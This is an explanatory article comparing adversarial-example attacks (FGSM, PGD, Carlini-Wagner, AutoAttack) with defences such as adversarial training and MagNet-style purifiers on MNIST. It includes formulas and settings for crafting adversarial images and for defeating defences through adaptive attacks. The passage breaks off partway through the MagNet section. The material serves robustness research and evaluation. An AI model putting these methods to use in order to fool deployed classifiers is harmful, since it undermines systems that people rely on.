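# How MagNet, Defense-GAN, other purifiers and adversarial training compare on MNIST under FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks

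## MNIST, the perturbation budget and what is being measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still label it correctly. For example, a neural network that reads nearly all clean digits correctly may mistake a handwritten 7 with a faint grey speckle for a 3. Researchers have looked for defences for more than a decade, and much of the early work used MNIST, a public set of small images of handwritten digits. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the number of papers at more than 3,000 and warned that it is often unclear which defences make a classifier more robust and which only make the usual attacks fail.

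Two kinds of defence recur in the MNIST literature. Purifiers clean the image before it reaches the classifier. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) passes the image through an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, and also rejects images that look too unlike ordinary digits. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generative network trained to produce digits, searches for the closest image that network can make, and classifies that image instead. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. The developer attacks it during training and teaches it to label the resulting adversarial examples correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out this procedure. Researchers usually test both kinds with FGSM, which takes a single step, PGD, which takes many small steps, and the Carlini-Wagner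 attack, which looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier err.

### The images and the classifier

MNIST holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Its makers mixed digits from employees of the American Census Bureau with digits from high-school students, shrank them, and centred each one in a frame of 28 by 28 grey pixels. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, stored in the original files as whole grey levels from 0 to 255. Papers on adversarial examples usually divide these by 255, so that pixel values run from 0 to 1. The task is easy, and an ordinary convolutional network reached 99.4% accuracy in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). That would leave 60 errors on the full test set, where a tenth of a percentage point is ten images.

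A classifier for MNIST turns the 784 pixel values into ten scores, the logits z₀ to z₉, one for each digit. The digit with the highest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

A loss function then measures how badly these probabilities fit the right answer. For an image whose correct digit is k, the usual choice, cross-entropy, is

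L = −log pₖ = −zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the network gives the right digit a probability of 0.99, the loss is about 0.01; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels, and for this the input gradient is the main tool. It is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, each of which gives the rate at which the loss grows as that pixel's value goes up. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out in terms of the logits:

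∇L = (pₖ − 1) ∇zₖ + Σ pⱼ ∇zⱼ, where the sum runs over the nine wrong digits j

A step along this gradient tends to lower the correct logit and raise the wrong ones, weighting each wrong digit by its current probability. When the network is almost certain of the right digit, pₖ is close to 1, every other pⱼ is close to 0, and the gradient nearly vanishes. This happens even if an adversarial example is close by, so an attacker following the gradient can miss it.

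### The norms and the budget

The size of the change to an image must be limited, since an attacker without limits could simply replace a 7 with a real 3. The change, written δ, is a list of 784 differences, one for each pixel. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one pixel. Its ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Some papers also use ℓ0, which counts the pixels that differ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest value of the chosen norm that the attacker may reach, and the altered pixels must still lie between 0 and 1.

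Under ℓ∞, a budget of ε = 0.1 lets the attacker move every pixel by up to 25.5 of the 255 grey levels. At ε = 0.3 the figure is 76.5, almost a third of the scale. The attacker may use that allowance on all pixels at once, and the ℓ2 length of such a change is

√(784 · ε²) = 28ε

which comes to 2.8 for ε = 0.1 and 8.4 for ε = 0.3. An ℓ2 budget of 2.8 permits something quite different. The attacker could spread it evenly and stay within 0.1 at each pixel, or could spend it on seven pixels and flip each of them from one end of the scale to the other (seven full changes have length √7, about 2.65). So a value of ε means nothing until the norm stands beside it.

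*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) reports that the median ℓ2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 9 could therefore replace at least half of the digits with real images of other digits, and no classifier could be blamed for the resulting errors. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4, which is nearly as large, but it rules out this replacement in practice. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so adding or removing a stroke changes its pixels by far more than 0.3. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read the digit under noise of that size. At ε = 0.5, the attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, so a paper that reports accuracy above chance at that budget has used a faulty attack.

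Norms only roughly measure what a person would notice. Carlini and colleagues still defend them because the limit is exact, so a claim about it can be proved wrong, and because a classifier that fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Resistance to small ℓp changes does not guarantee resistance to realistic ones.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and accuracy under attack

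Let C be the whole system, defence included, so that with a purifier C first cleans the image and then classifies it. Let hit(x) be 1 if C gives the correct label for x and 0 otherwise. For N test images xᵢ there are three quantities to keep apart:

- clean accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ hit(xᵢ)
- robust accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ min hit(xᵢ + δ), where the minimum runs over every change δ within the budget
- accuracy under attack = (1/N) Σᵢ hit(xᵢ + aᵢ), where aᵢ is the one change that a particular attack produces for image i

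The minimum makes robust accuracy a worst-case measure, so an image counts only if C labels it correctly under every permitted change. Since δ = 0 is permitted, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The attack's change aᵢ is also permitted, so the minimum for image i is at most hit(xᵢ + aᵢ), and accuracy under any single attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an image does not count toward robust accuracy, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed.

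Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 20 of 100 digits and another fools it on 30, with 10 digits in common. Accuracy is 80% under the first attack and 70% under the second, but together they fool the classifier on 40 digits, so robust accuracy is at most 60%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to take the worst result for each image, rather than report only an average for each attack.

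Checking every permitted change is impossible. Even if pixels could take only whole grey levels, each would have at least 26 permitted values at ε = 0.1, which makes more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ versions of one digit. Croce and colleagues note that the exact computation for ℓp budgets is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases in reasonable time), even for networks with a single layer. A mathematical proof can sometimes establish a minimum for robust accuracy, called certified accuracy. This is the share of test images for which someone has proved that no change within the budget alters the correct answer. It is often much lower than robust accuracy, especially if the developer did not train the network with the proof in mind.

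One known reason an attack can overestimate robustness is that it maximises a loss, and a high loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose one permitted change leaves the correct digit with probability 0.4 and splits the remaining 0.6 equally among the nine others. The loss is 0.92, but the classifier is still right. Another change gives the correct digit 0.45 and a single wrong digit 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the classifier is now wrong. An attack that keeps the point with the highest loss would return the first change and miss the second. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that maximising such a surrogate loss does not guarantee more misclassification, so one should expect these attacks to overestimate robustness even before running them.

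A second cause is the vanishing gradient. If the correct logit is 10 and the others are 0, each wrong digit has a probability of about 0.00005. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change the network's decisions, but the wrong probabilities drop below 10⁻⁴³ and the computed gradient is practically zero. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Croce and Hein found it in a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. At the original logit scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved little. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack measured the classifier's robustness much more accurately.

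Such errors have been common. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, had earlier used attacks that need no gradients to reduce the accuracy of several then-recent defences to close to zero.

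Many papers use "robust accuracy" to mean accuracy under a particular attack, which obscures the fact that this figure is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines the term as the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under one fixed attack, PGD with 20 steps. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the standard report on a new robust model gives its clean accuracy and its "robust accuracy" under a standardised attack such as AutoAttack.

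MagNet can reject an image instead of classifying it. Meng and Chen count the decision on an attacked image as correct if the system either labels the image correctly or rejects it as adversarial, while a clean image counts only if it is labelled correctly. A system that rejected everything would therefore score 100% under attack and 0% on clean images. The rule is defensible where a refusal does little harm, but the resulting figure is not directly comparable with the accuracy of a classifier that must always answer.

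### What the attacker knows

Accuracy under attack also depends on how much information the attacker has about the system:

| Attacker | The classifier | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | parameters unknown | parameters unknown |
| Oblivious | parameters known | ignored, as if there were none |
| Grey-box | parameters known | known to be in use, parameters unknown |
| White-box | parameters known | parameters known |

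For adversarial training the defence is the classifier, so the two middle rows apply mainly to purifiers and other add-ons.

Papers use these names differently. Meng and Chen assume that the attacker knows the classifier, and they call an attack black-box when the attacker doesn't know the defence's parameters. Their black-box tests use adversarial examples made against the bare classifier, which are oblivious attacks in the table's terms. Their grey-box attacker knows everything about MagNet except its parameters, including its structure and training set. Carlini and Wagner call nearly the same attacker black-box. For Samangouei and colleagues, a black-box attacker has access to neither the classifier nor the defence. This attacker starts with 150 images from the test set, adds synthetic ones, and queries the system to label them. The attacker then trains a substitute network on the labelled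 images and attacks it, relying on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples for one network to fool another. The "black-box" accuracies in the MagNet and Defense-GAN papers therefore measure robustness to different kinds of attacker, even at the same ε.

The white-box figure deserves the most weight. Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public, and Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers. They allow a defender to keep a small secret, like a cipher's key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. They regard resistance to an attacker who does not know that a defence exists as a bare minimum, which does not show how the defence would fare against the next attack.

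An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. A white-box attacker knows everything about the defence, but running a stock attack with default settings makes no use of that knowledge, and the attack may fail for reasons that a small change would remove. For example, if a purifier contains a step with no usable gradient, the attacker can run the purifier normally but compute the gradient as if that step returned its input unchanged.

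Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had been published with adaptive tests, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, so they concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. RobustBench relies on an automatic attack and therefore excludes classifiers that make random choices or run an optimisation loop at test time. Defense-GAN does both, so a credible accuracy figure for it requires an attack designed for it by hand.

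## How the FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks work and how their strength differs

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all use the classifier's gradient to find adversarial examples. FGSM and PGD try to raise the loss as much as possible while keeping the perturbation within a fixed limit, ε. The Carlini-Wagner attack has no such limit, so its results are not directly comparable with accuracies at a fixed ε. Even at the same ε, the choice of attack and its settings can change a classifier's measured accuracy by several percentage points, and sometimes far more.

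### FGSM: one step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It treats the loss near an image x as if it were a linear function of the pixels. If g is the input gradient, then for a small change δ

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢ δᵢ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the other pixels do. The attacker can therefore maximise the sum one pixel at a time, by raising a pixel by ε where gᵢ is positive and lowering it by ε where gᵢ is negative:

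x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The predicted rise in the loss is ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|, which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient g. The attacker then clips any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1, and the attack needs only one gradient computation.

FGSM is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier separates 3s from 7s with a score s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b and outputs "7" when s is positive. For a real 7, the loss rises as s falls, so FGSM lowers every pixel with a positive weight by ε and raises every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The score drops by ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|. No other change within the budget can lower it further, because each pixel's change already reduces the score as much as ε allows.

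For example, let all 784 weights have size 0.02, some positive and some negative. Their ℓ1 norm is 15.68, so at ε = 0.1 FGSM moves the score by 1.568. A 7 with a score of 1.2, to which logistic regression gives a probability of 0.77, ends up at −0.368 with a probability of 0.41, and the classifier now answers "3". If the attacker instead moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random, the typical shift would be only 0.056, which is 28 times smaller. (On a real digit, clipping reduces the FGSM shift, since a black pixel cannot get any darker. The clipped attack is still the best one available against a linear classifier.)

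Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error of a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the MNIST digits altered by FGSM, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They took this as evidence that deep networks behave almost linearly.

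Later evidence on how linear networks are is mixed. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), however, reports that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. Both can be true because a network's output can change slope often but only slightly along a line, though any change in slope makes FGSM an approximation.

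A small example shows how a bend can defeat it. Take a two-class classifier and an image in which only one pixel matters. The pixel is black, the budget is 0.3, and raising the pixel by δ gives the loss

L(δ) = 0.4 + 6δ − 20δ²

With two classes, the classifier errs once the loss exceeds log 2, about 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability below one half. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full 0.3. But the loss peaks at δ = 0.15 and falls back to 0.4 by δ = 0.3, so the attack fails. An attacker who takes steps of 0.05 and recomputes the slope each time gets losses of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.85, and succeeds at the second step. A single shorter step would also have worked here, but with 784 pixels whose effects on the loss depend on one another, there may be no single step length that suits them all.

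Tramèr, Kurakin and others proposed a variant of FGSM in 2017, usually called RAND+FGSM. The attacker first moves every pixel up or down at random by a small amount α, then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α from there. This helps when the gradient at the original image is unusually small or misleading. Like FGSM, it takes only one gradient step and can overshoot.

### PGD: many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the signed step and keeps the result within the budget. Under ℓ∞ it works as follows:

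1. Choose a random starting point within ε of the original image at every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a step size α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any pixel that is more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted value, and every pixel must stay between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
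6. Restart from a new random point, if the attacker can afford it, and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)))

where Π is the projection. For a pixel that starts at 0.1 with ε = 0.3, the permitted range is 0 to 0.4, so a step that takes it to 0.41 ends at 0.4.

The step size has to suit the number of steps. On the curved loss above, an attacker with a step size of 0.3 jumps back and forth between δ = 0 and δ = 0.3 and never finds the error between them. An attacker who takes forty steps of 0.001 only reaches δ = 0.04, where the loss is 0.61 and the classifier is still right. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, which is enough to move a black pixel from 0 to the edge of the budget with some steps left for changes of direction.

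Restarts matter because the loss has many local peaks, and a run that climbs one of them may miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses lay close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would find much better peaks. Even so, more steps and restarts lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST classifier at ε = 0.3:

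| White-box attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The strongest attack in this table computes 2,000 gradients per image, while FGSM computes one. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) later reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 88.21% by tuning PGD's optimiser, step size and loss. The measured error rate is therefore 4.4% under FGSM and 11.8% under tuned PGD, for the same classifier and budget. A figure labelled "PGD, ε = 0.3" is incomplete without the attack's settings.

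The iteration count is a poor guide to an attack's strength. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations. Changing the loss function made more difference. Across 43 classifiers, the best of their ordinary PGD variants left average accuracy at 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the logit margin that Carlini and Wagner use. On the MNIST classifier in the table, however, a 40-step attack was slightly weaker with the logit margin, leaving accuracy at 94.0%, compared with 93.2% with cross-entropy.

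The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. Some papers call it PGD, including Kalaria's *BTP report* (2022), which starts at the original image and sets the number of steps to 2ε/α + 2, rounded down. This gives 62 steps for ε = 0.3 and α = 0.01. Without randomness, every run on a deterministic classifier gives the same result, so restarts don't help. If the gradient at the original image is exactly zero, BIM leaves the image unchanged.

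### An undefended classifier under FGSM and PGD

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, measured both attacks on an ordinary MNIST classifier with no defence. They trained a small convolutional network with two convolutional layers for two passes over the training set, and it reached 98.63% clean accuracy. Their PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from one random start. Both attacks were white-box, with ℓ∞ budgets:

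| ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Gap in percentage points | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.63% | none | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 97.67% | 0.09 | 97.58% |
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 1.13 | 93.90% |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 9.48 | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 27.73 | 32.47% |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 21.87 | 6.02% |
| 0.30 | 1.72% | 1.31 | 0.41% |

FGSM and PGD are nearly equal in strength at ε = 0.02, as expected if the loss is close to linear over such a short distance. The gap is widest at ε = 0.15, where PGD fools the network on almost 28% more of the test set. At ε = 0.3, both attacks fool it on nearly every image. Comparing them at only the smallest or largest ε would therefore make the choice of attack seem unimportant.

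In one example, the network correctly classified a clean 7 with a confidence of 0.9986. After an FGSM step at ε = 0.15, it classified the image as a 1 with a confidence of 0.7069.

PGD runs for only twenty steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so a black pixel that starts at 0 cannot reach the 0.3 that the largest budget allows. This matters little here because accuracy is already below 1% at that budget, but the same settings could considerably overstate the robustness of a well-defended network.

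Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, bit-depth reduction, which rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before classification. On the PGD images for ε = 0.15, it raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. The levels are about 0.067 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so rounding moves a pixel by at most 0.033. A black pixel that the attacker had raised to 0.15 would be rounded to 0.133, and most of the change would remain. The attack was oblivious, meaning that it did not account for the rounding, so 46.56% does not measure accuracy against an attack that does. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration.

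They repeated the PGD test at ε = 0.15 with five random seeds, which changed only the attack's starting point. Accuracy ranged from 32.36% to 32.54%, with a mean of 32.44% and a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points, and the defence added between 14.08 and 14.60 points. The random starting point therefore explains almost none of the gain. However, all five runs used the same trained network, and accuracy can vary much more between undefended networks. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on clean digits kept 6.4% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3, compared with 1.72% here.

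### The Carlini-Wagner attack: the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner reversed the problem. Instead of fixing a budget and maximising the loss, the attacker requires an error and minimises the size of the change. For a chosen wrong digit t, the ℓ2 version of the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with all pixels between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

Here the z values are the logits at x′. The difference inside f is the logit margin, the amount by which the strongest other digit leads the target. Suppose the logit is 9 for the digit 7 and 6 for the target digit 3, with all other digits lower. The margin is 9 − 6 = 3, and the attacker changes the image to lower it. The attack succeeds when the margin becomes negative, because the target then has the highest logit. For an attacker who wants any wrong answer, *CAAD 2018* (2018) writes the margin as the correct digit's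 logit minus the highest wrong one.

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's score must lead the others before a larger lead stops helping the attacker. At κ = 0, f reaches its minimum once the target ties for the highest score, so the attacker then only shrinks the change and stops just across the decision boundary. At κ = 5, the attacker keeps pushing until the target leads by 5, which takes a larger change but usually produces an example that transfers better to other networks. κ matters for defences that alter or inspect the image, since slight cleaning may undo a barely misclassified example. In a 2017 study of ten detection methods, Carlini and Wagner found six much less effective against high-confidence examples than their creators had believed, even though the attacker ignored the detector.

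The constant c sets how heavily f is weighted relative to the size of the change to the image. If c is too small, the sum of the two terms is smallest when the image is left unchanged, so the attack fails. If c is too large, the first steps reduce f as fast as possible, regardless of how much they change the image. The attacker therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack, they used 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. They noted that 1,000 steps usually came close to the best result.

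Carlini and Wagner keep each pixel between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1), then optimise w without constraints. They tested seven choices for the loss term f. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, did worst. With softmax probabilities, the gradient is tiny near the original image and grows rapidly towards the decision boundary, so no single weight c suits the whole path. The logit margin changes more evenly.

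There is also an ℓ∞ version. Minimising the largest change directly works badly, because the gradient then affects only the one pixel that has changed most, and the attacker ends up alternating between two such pixels. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every pixel whose change exceeds a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time all changes fit under it. They compared this version with one-step and iterative FGSM on an ordinary MNIST network with 99.5% clean accuracy. For each attack they looked for the smallest ℓ∞ change that turned a digit into a randomly chosen wrong one:

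| Attack | Success rate | Average ℓ∞ change when successful |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42% | 0.26 |
| Iterative FGSM (BIM) | 100% | 0.19 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 100% | 0.16 |

FGSM failed on most images at every step length tested. Taking many steps instead of one made much more difference than replacing BIM with the more elaborate Carlini-Wagner attack. The ℓ2 version of Carlini-Wagner also succeeded on every image, with an average perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.76.

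An attack with no limit on the size of its changes will nearly always succeed, so 0% accuracy under the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack is little evidence about a defence unless the length of the changes is also reported. A "CW" row in a table at fixed ε therefore needs an explanation, and papers use the label for different things. One option is to count an attack as successful only if its change lies within the budget. This gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but a loose one if the budget is in ℓ∞, because the attack minimises a different norm. For example, an ℓ2 change of length 1.5 could move ten pixels by 0.47 each and exceed ε = 0.3, even when a different change within the budget would have fooled the classifier.

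Kalaria instead clips the Carlini-Wagner result into the ε-ball. In this example, clipping would reduce each of the ten changes from 0.47 to 0.3, and the classifier might well give the right answer again. Mądry and colleagues optimise the Carlini-Wagner loss with PGD, which keeps the attack within the budget throughout. Their "CW" rows therefore don't measure how the original minimum-change attack would perform.

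### Gradient masking and its warning signs

All these attacks depend on useful gradients, so gradient masking can make a defence look far more robust than it is.

In defensive distillation, a well-known case, the developer trains the network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, and removes the division afterwards. The network learns to compensate for the division, so removing it leaves the logits about T times too large. At T = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. With logits that large, the cross-entropy gradient often rounds to exactly zero. The defence's inventors had reported that attack success on MNIST fell from 91% at T = 1 to 0.5% at T = 100. Using the logit margin as the loss, Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image, with an average ℓ2 change of 2.2, compared with 1.76 for an ordinary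 network.

Other defences mask gradients by design. Tramèr and colleagues also broke one of these, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient at one point gives almost no information about the next.

Several patterns in published results suggest masking:

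- **One step beats many.** With the same information and budget, a well-tuned PGD attack should do at least as well as FGSM. If FGSM does better, the gradients are probably leading the later steps astray. Networks trained on FGSM examples can show this pattern and then fail under PGD. Croce and Hein found a related sign: the classifiers on which a huge step size of 2ε worked best were mainly those with masked gradients.
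- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack and ignore the extra information, so knowing more cannot make the best available attack weaker. If adversarial examples from a substitute network work better than those made directly against the defence, the direct attack has failed to use what it knows.
- **Accuracy does not reach zero at a huge budget.** From ε = 0.5 upwards, where a uniform grey square is within reach, the classifier can do no better than guess. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 under FGSM alone. That result has to be an artefact of the attack.

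Comparisons between black-box and white-box attacks should use the strongest attack of each kind. On the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues, FGSM examples from a network with a different architecture left accuracy at 95.4%, slightly below the 95.6% under white-box FGSM. This small reversal, which alone would suggest gradient masking, reflects the weakness of FGSM, because white-box PGD with restarts lowered accuracy to 89.3%, well below every black-box result in the paper. The absence of warning signs does not prove that the gradients are sound, because all the attacks tried may share a weakness.

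### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test a classifier without tuning anything. Its four attacks are:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, a form of PGD that sets its own step size.
- Auto-PGD with a rescaled logit margin, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong digits.
- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for a small change across the nearest decision boundary, also aimed at each wrong digit.
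- Square Attack, a black-box method that changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs no gradients and makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The attacks fail in different ways, and Square Attack in particular can fool a classifier whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found so far. It does the same if the step size was left unchanged at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. The large early steps let the attack explore the permitted region before smaller steps search for a higher loss near the best point.

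The rescaled margin is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. For a correct digit k it is

DLR = −(zₖ − maxᵢ≠ₖ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct digit has the logit 10 and the next two have 4 and 1, the DLR is −6/9, or about −0.67. Multiplying all logits by 100 changes the plain margin from 6 to 600 but leaves the DLR at −0.67, so a defence cannot hide its gradients merely by inflating the logits. The version that AutoAttack aims at particular digits uses a slightly different denominator but has the same property.

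AutoAttack works best on deterministic classifiers, which always give the same output for the same image. Many purifiers add random noise or start from a random point, so the loss can vary randomly for the same image. *ADBM* (2024), a paper on purification, suggests that this may interfere with Auto-PGD's rule for adjusting its step size. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker runs the randomised system several times on the same image and averages the gradients.

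AutoAttack has a separate version for randomised defences, called "rand", which keeps only two Auto-PGD attacks and adds EOT. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) reports that the standard version sometimes reduced accuracy further than "rand", so it gives the lower of the two results. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) partly attributes this to how AutoAttack's code selects samples. After a correction, AutoAttack's results came close to those of 20-step PGD with ten EOT samples, but on one purifier it took nearly 25 hours, five times as long as PGD.

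The evidence comes mainly from CIFAR-10 and purifiers that use diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it step by step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found PGD with EOT generally stronger than AutoAttack on these purifiers, and the difference grew as the purifier added more noise. One purifier's accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.38% or 46.84%, depending on how the attacker computed the gradient through purification.

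The choice of attack can reverse a ranking. In *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024), adversarial training did better than purification under PGD with EOT, but worse under AutoAttack. *ADBM* tests adversarially trained classifiers with AutoAttack and purifiers with PGD with EOT, so that each defence faces the attack known to work well against it. The two sets of results come from different attacks, but the comparison is fairer than if both defences faced an attack that one of them disrupts.

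## Purification with autoencoders: MagNet and its successors

MagNet uses small autoencoders to reject suspicious images and clean the rest. It stopped almost every attack in its designers' main tests, where the attacker did not take the defence into account. An attacker who does so can defeat MagNet with slightly larger changes to the image, and a later attack defeats it even without doing so. Two successors, PuVAE and APuDAE, use autoencoders differently, but their designers did not report results against the strongest attacks possible on these designs.

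### Autoencoders and the surface of ordinary digits

An autoencoder has two parts. An encoder e turns an image x into a list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder d turns the code back into an image:

ae(x) = d(e(x))

The developer trains both parts to make ae(x) as close as possible to x, usually by minimising the mean squared difference over the training images. The distance ‖x − ae(x)‖ is the reconstruction error.

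An autoencoder could copy any image by passing every pixel through, so designers usually restrict the code. *Security Matters* (2018), a survey of attacks and defences, mentions codes of 10 or 50 numbers for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Such a short code can't describe an arbitrary image, but it can describe most digits, because digits vary in relatively few ways, such as slant and stroke width.

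Researchers assume that digits lie near a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the 784-dimensional space of all images. MagNet also relies on the assumption that adversarial examples usually lie off this surface. In *A Two-Pronged Defense against Adversarial Examples*, the slides for a talk on MagNet, Meng and Chen divide adversarial examples into those far from the surface, which the classifier was not trained to handle, and those close to it, where the classifier generalises poorly.

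Suppose images had only two pixels, and both pixels had the same value in every normal image. Normal images would then lie on a line. Given the input (0.6, 0.4), a well-trained autoencoder would return (0.5, 0.5), the nearest point on the line. The reconstruction error would be 0.14, the distance to the line. The same network thus measures how abnormal an image is and produces a cleaned version of it.

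Real autoencoders only approximate this, because training on clean images does not determine what the network does with images far from them. MagNet's MNIST networks are also much cruder than the idea of a short code suggests. One of its two autoencoders never shrinks the image. It holds three 28 by 28 maps, or 2,352 numbers, three times as many as the input. The other narrows to 588 numbers. The main restriction on these networks is their small number of filters. The one that doesn't shrink the image has only 142 adjustable parameters, and each pixel of its output depends on a 7 by 7 patch of the input. It can learn what pen strokes look like at close range, but it cannot detect whether the whole image is a digit.

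### MagNet's detectors and reformer

MagNet handles an incoming image x in three steps:

1. One or more detectors examine x. If any of them judges it adversarial, MagNet rejects it.
2. Otherwise the reformer, an autoencoder, replaces x with ae(x).
3. The classifier labels ae(x).

MagNet doesn't require retraining the classifier, and its autoencoders learn only from clean images. Meng and Chen saw this as an advantage over defences trained on examples from particular attacks, which might not work against other attacks.

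The simpler kind of detector rejects an image when its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold t:

‖x − ae(x)‖ₚ > t

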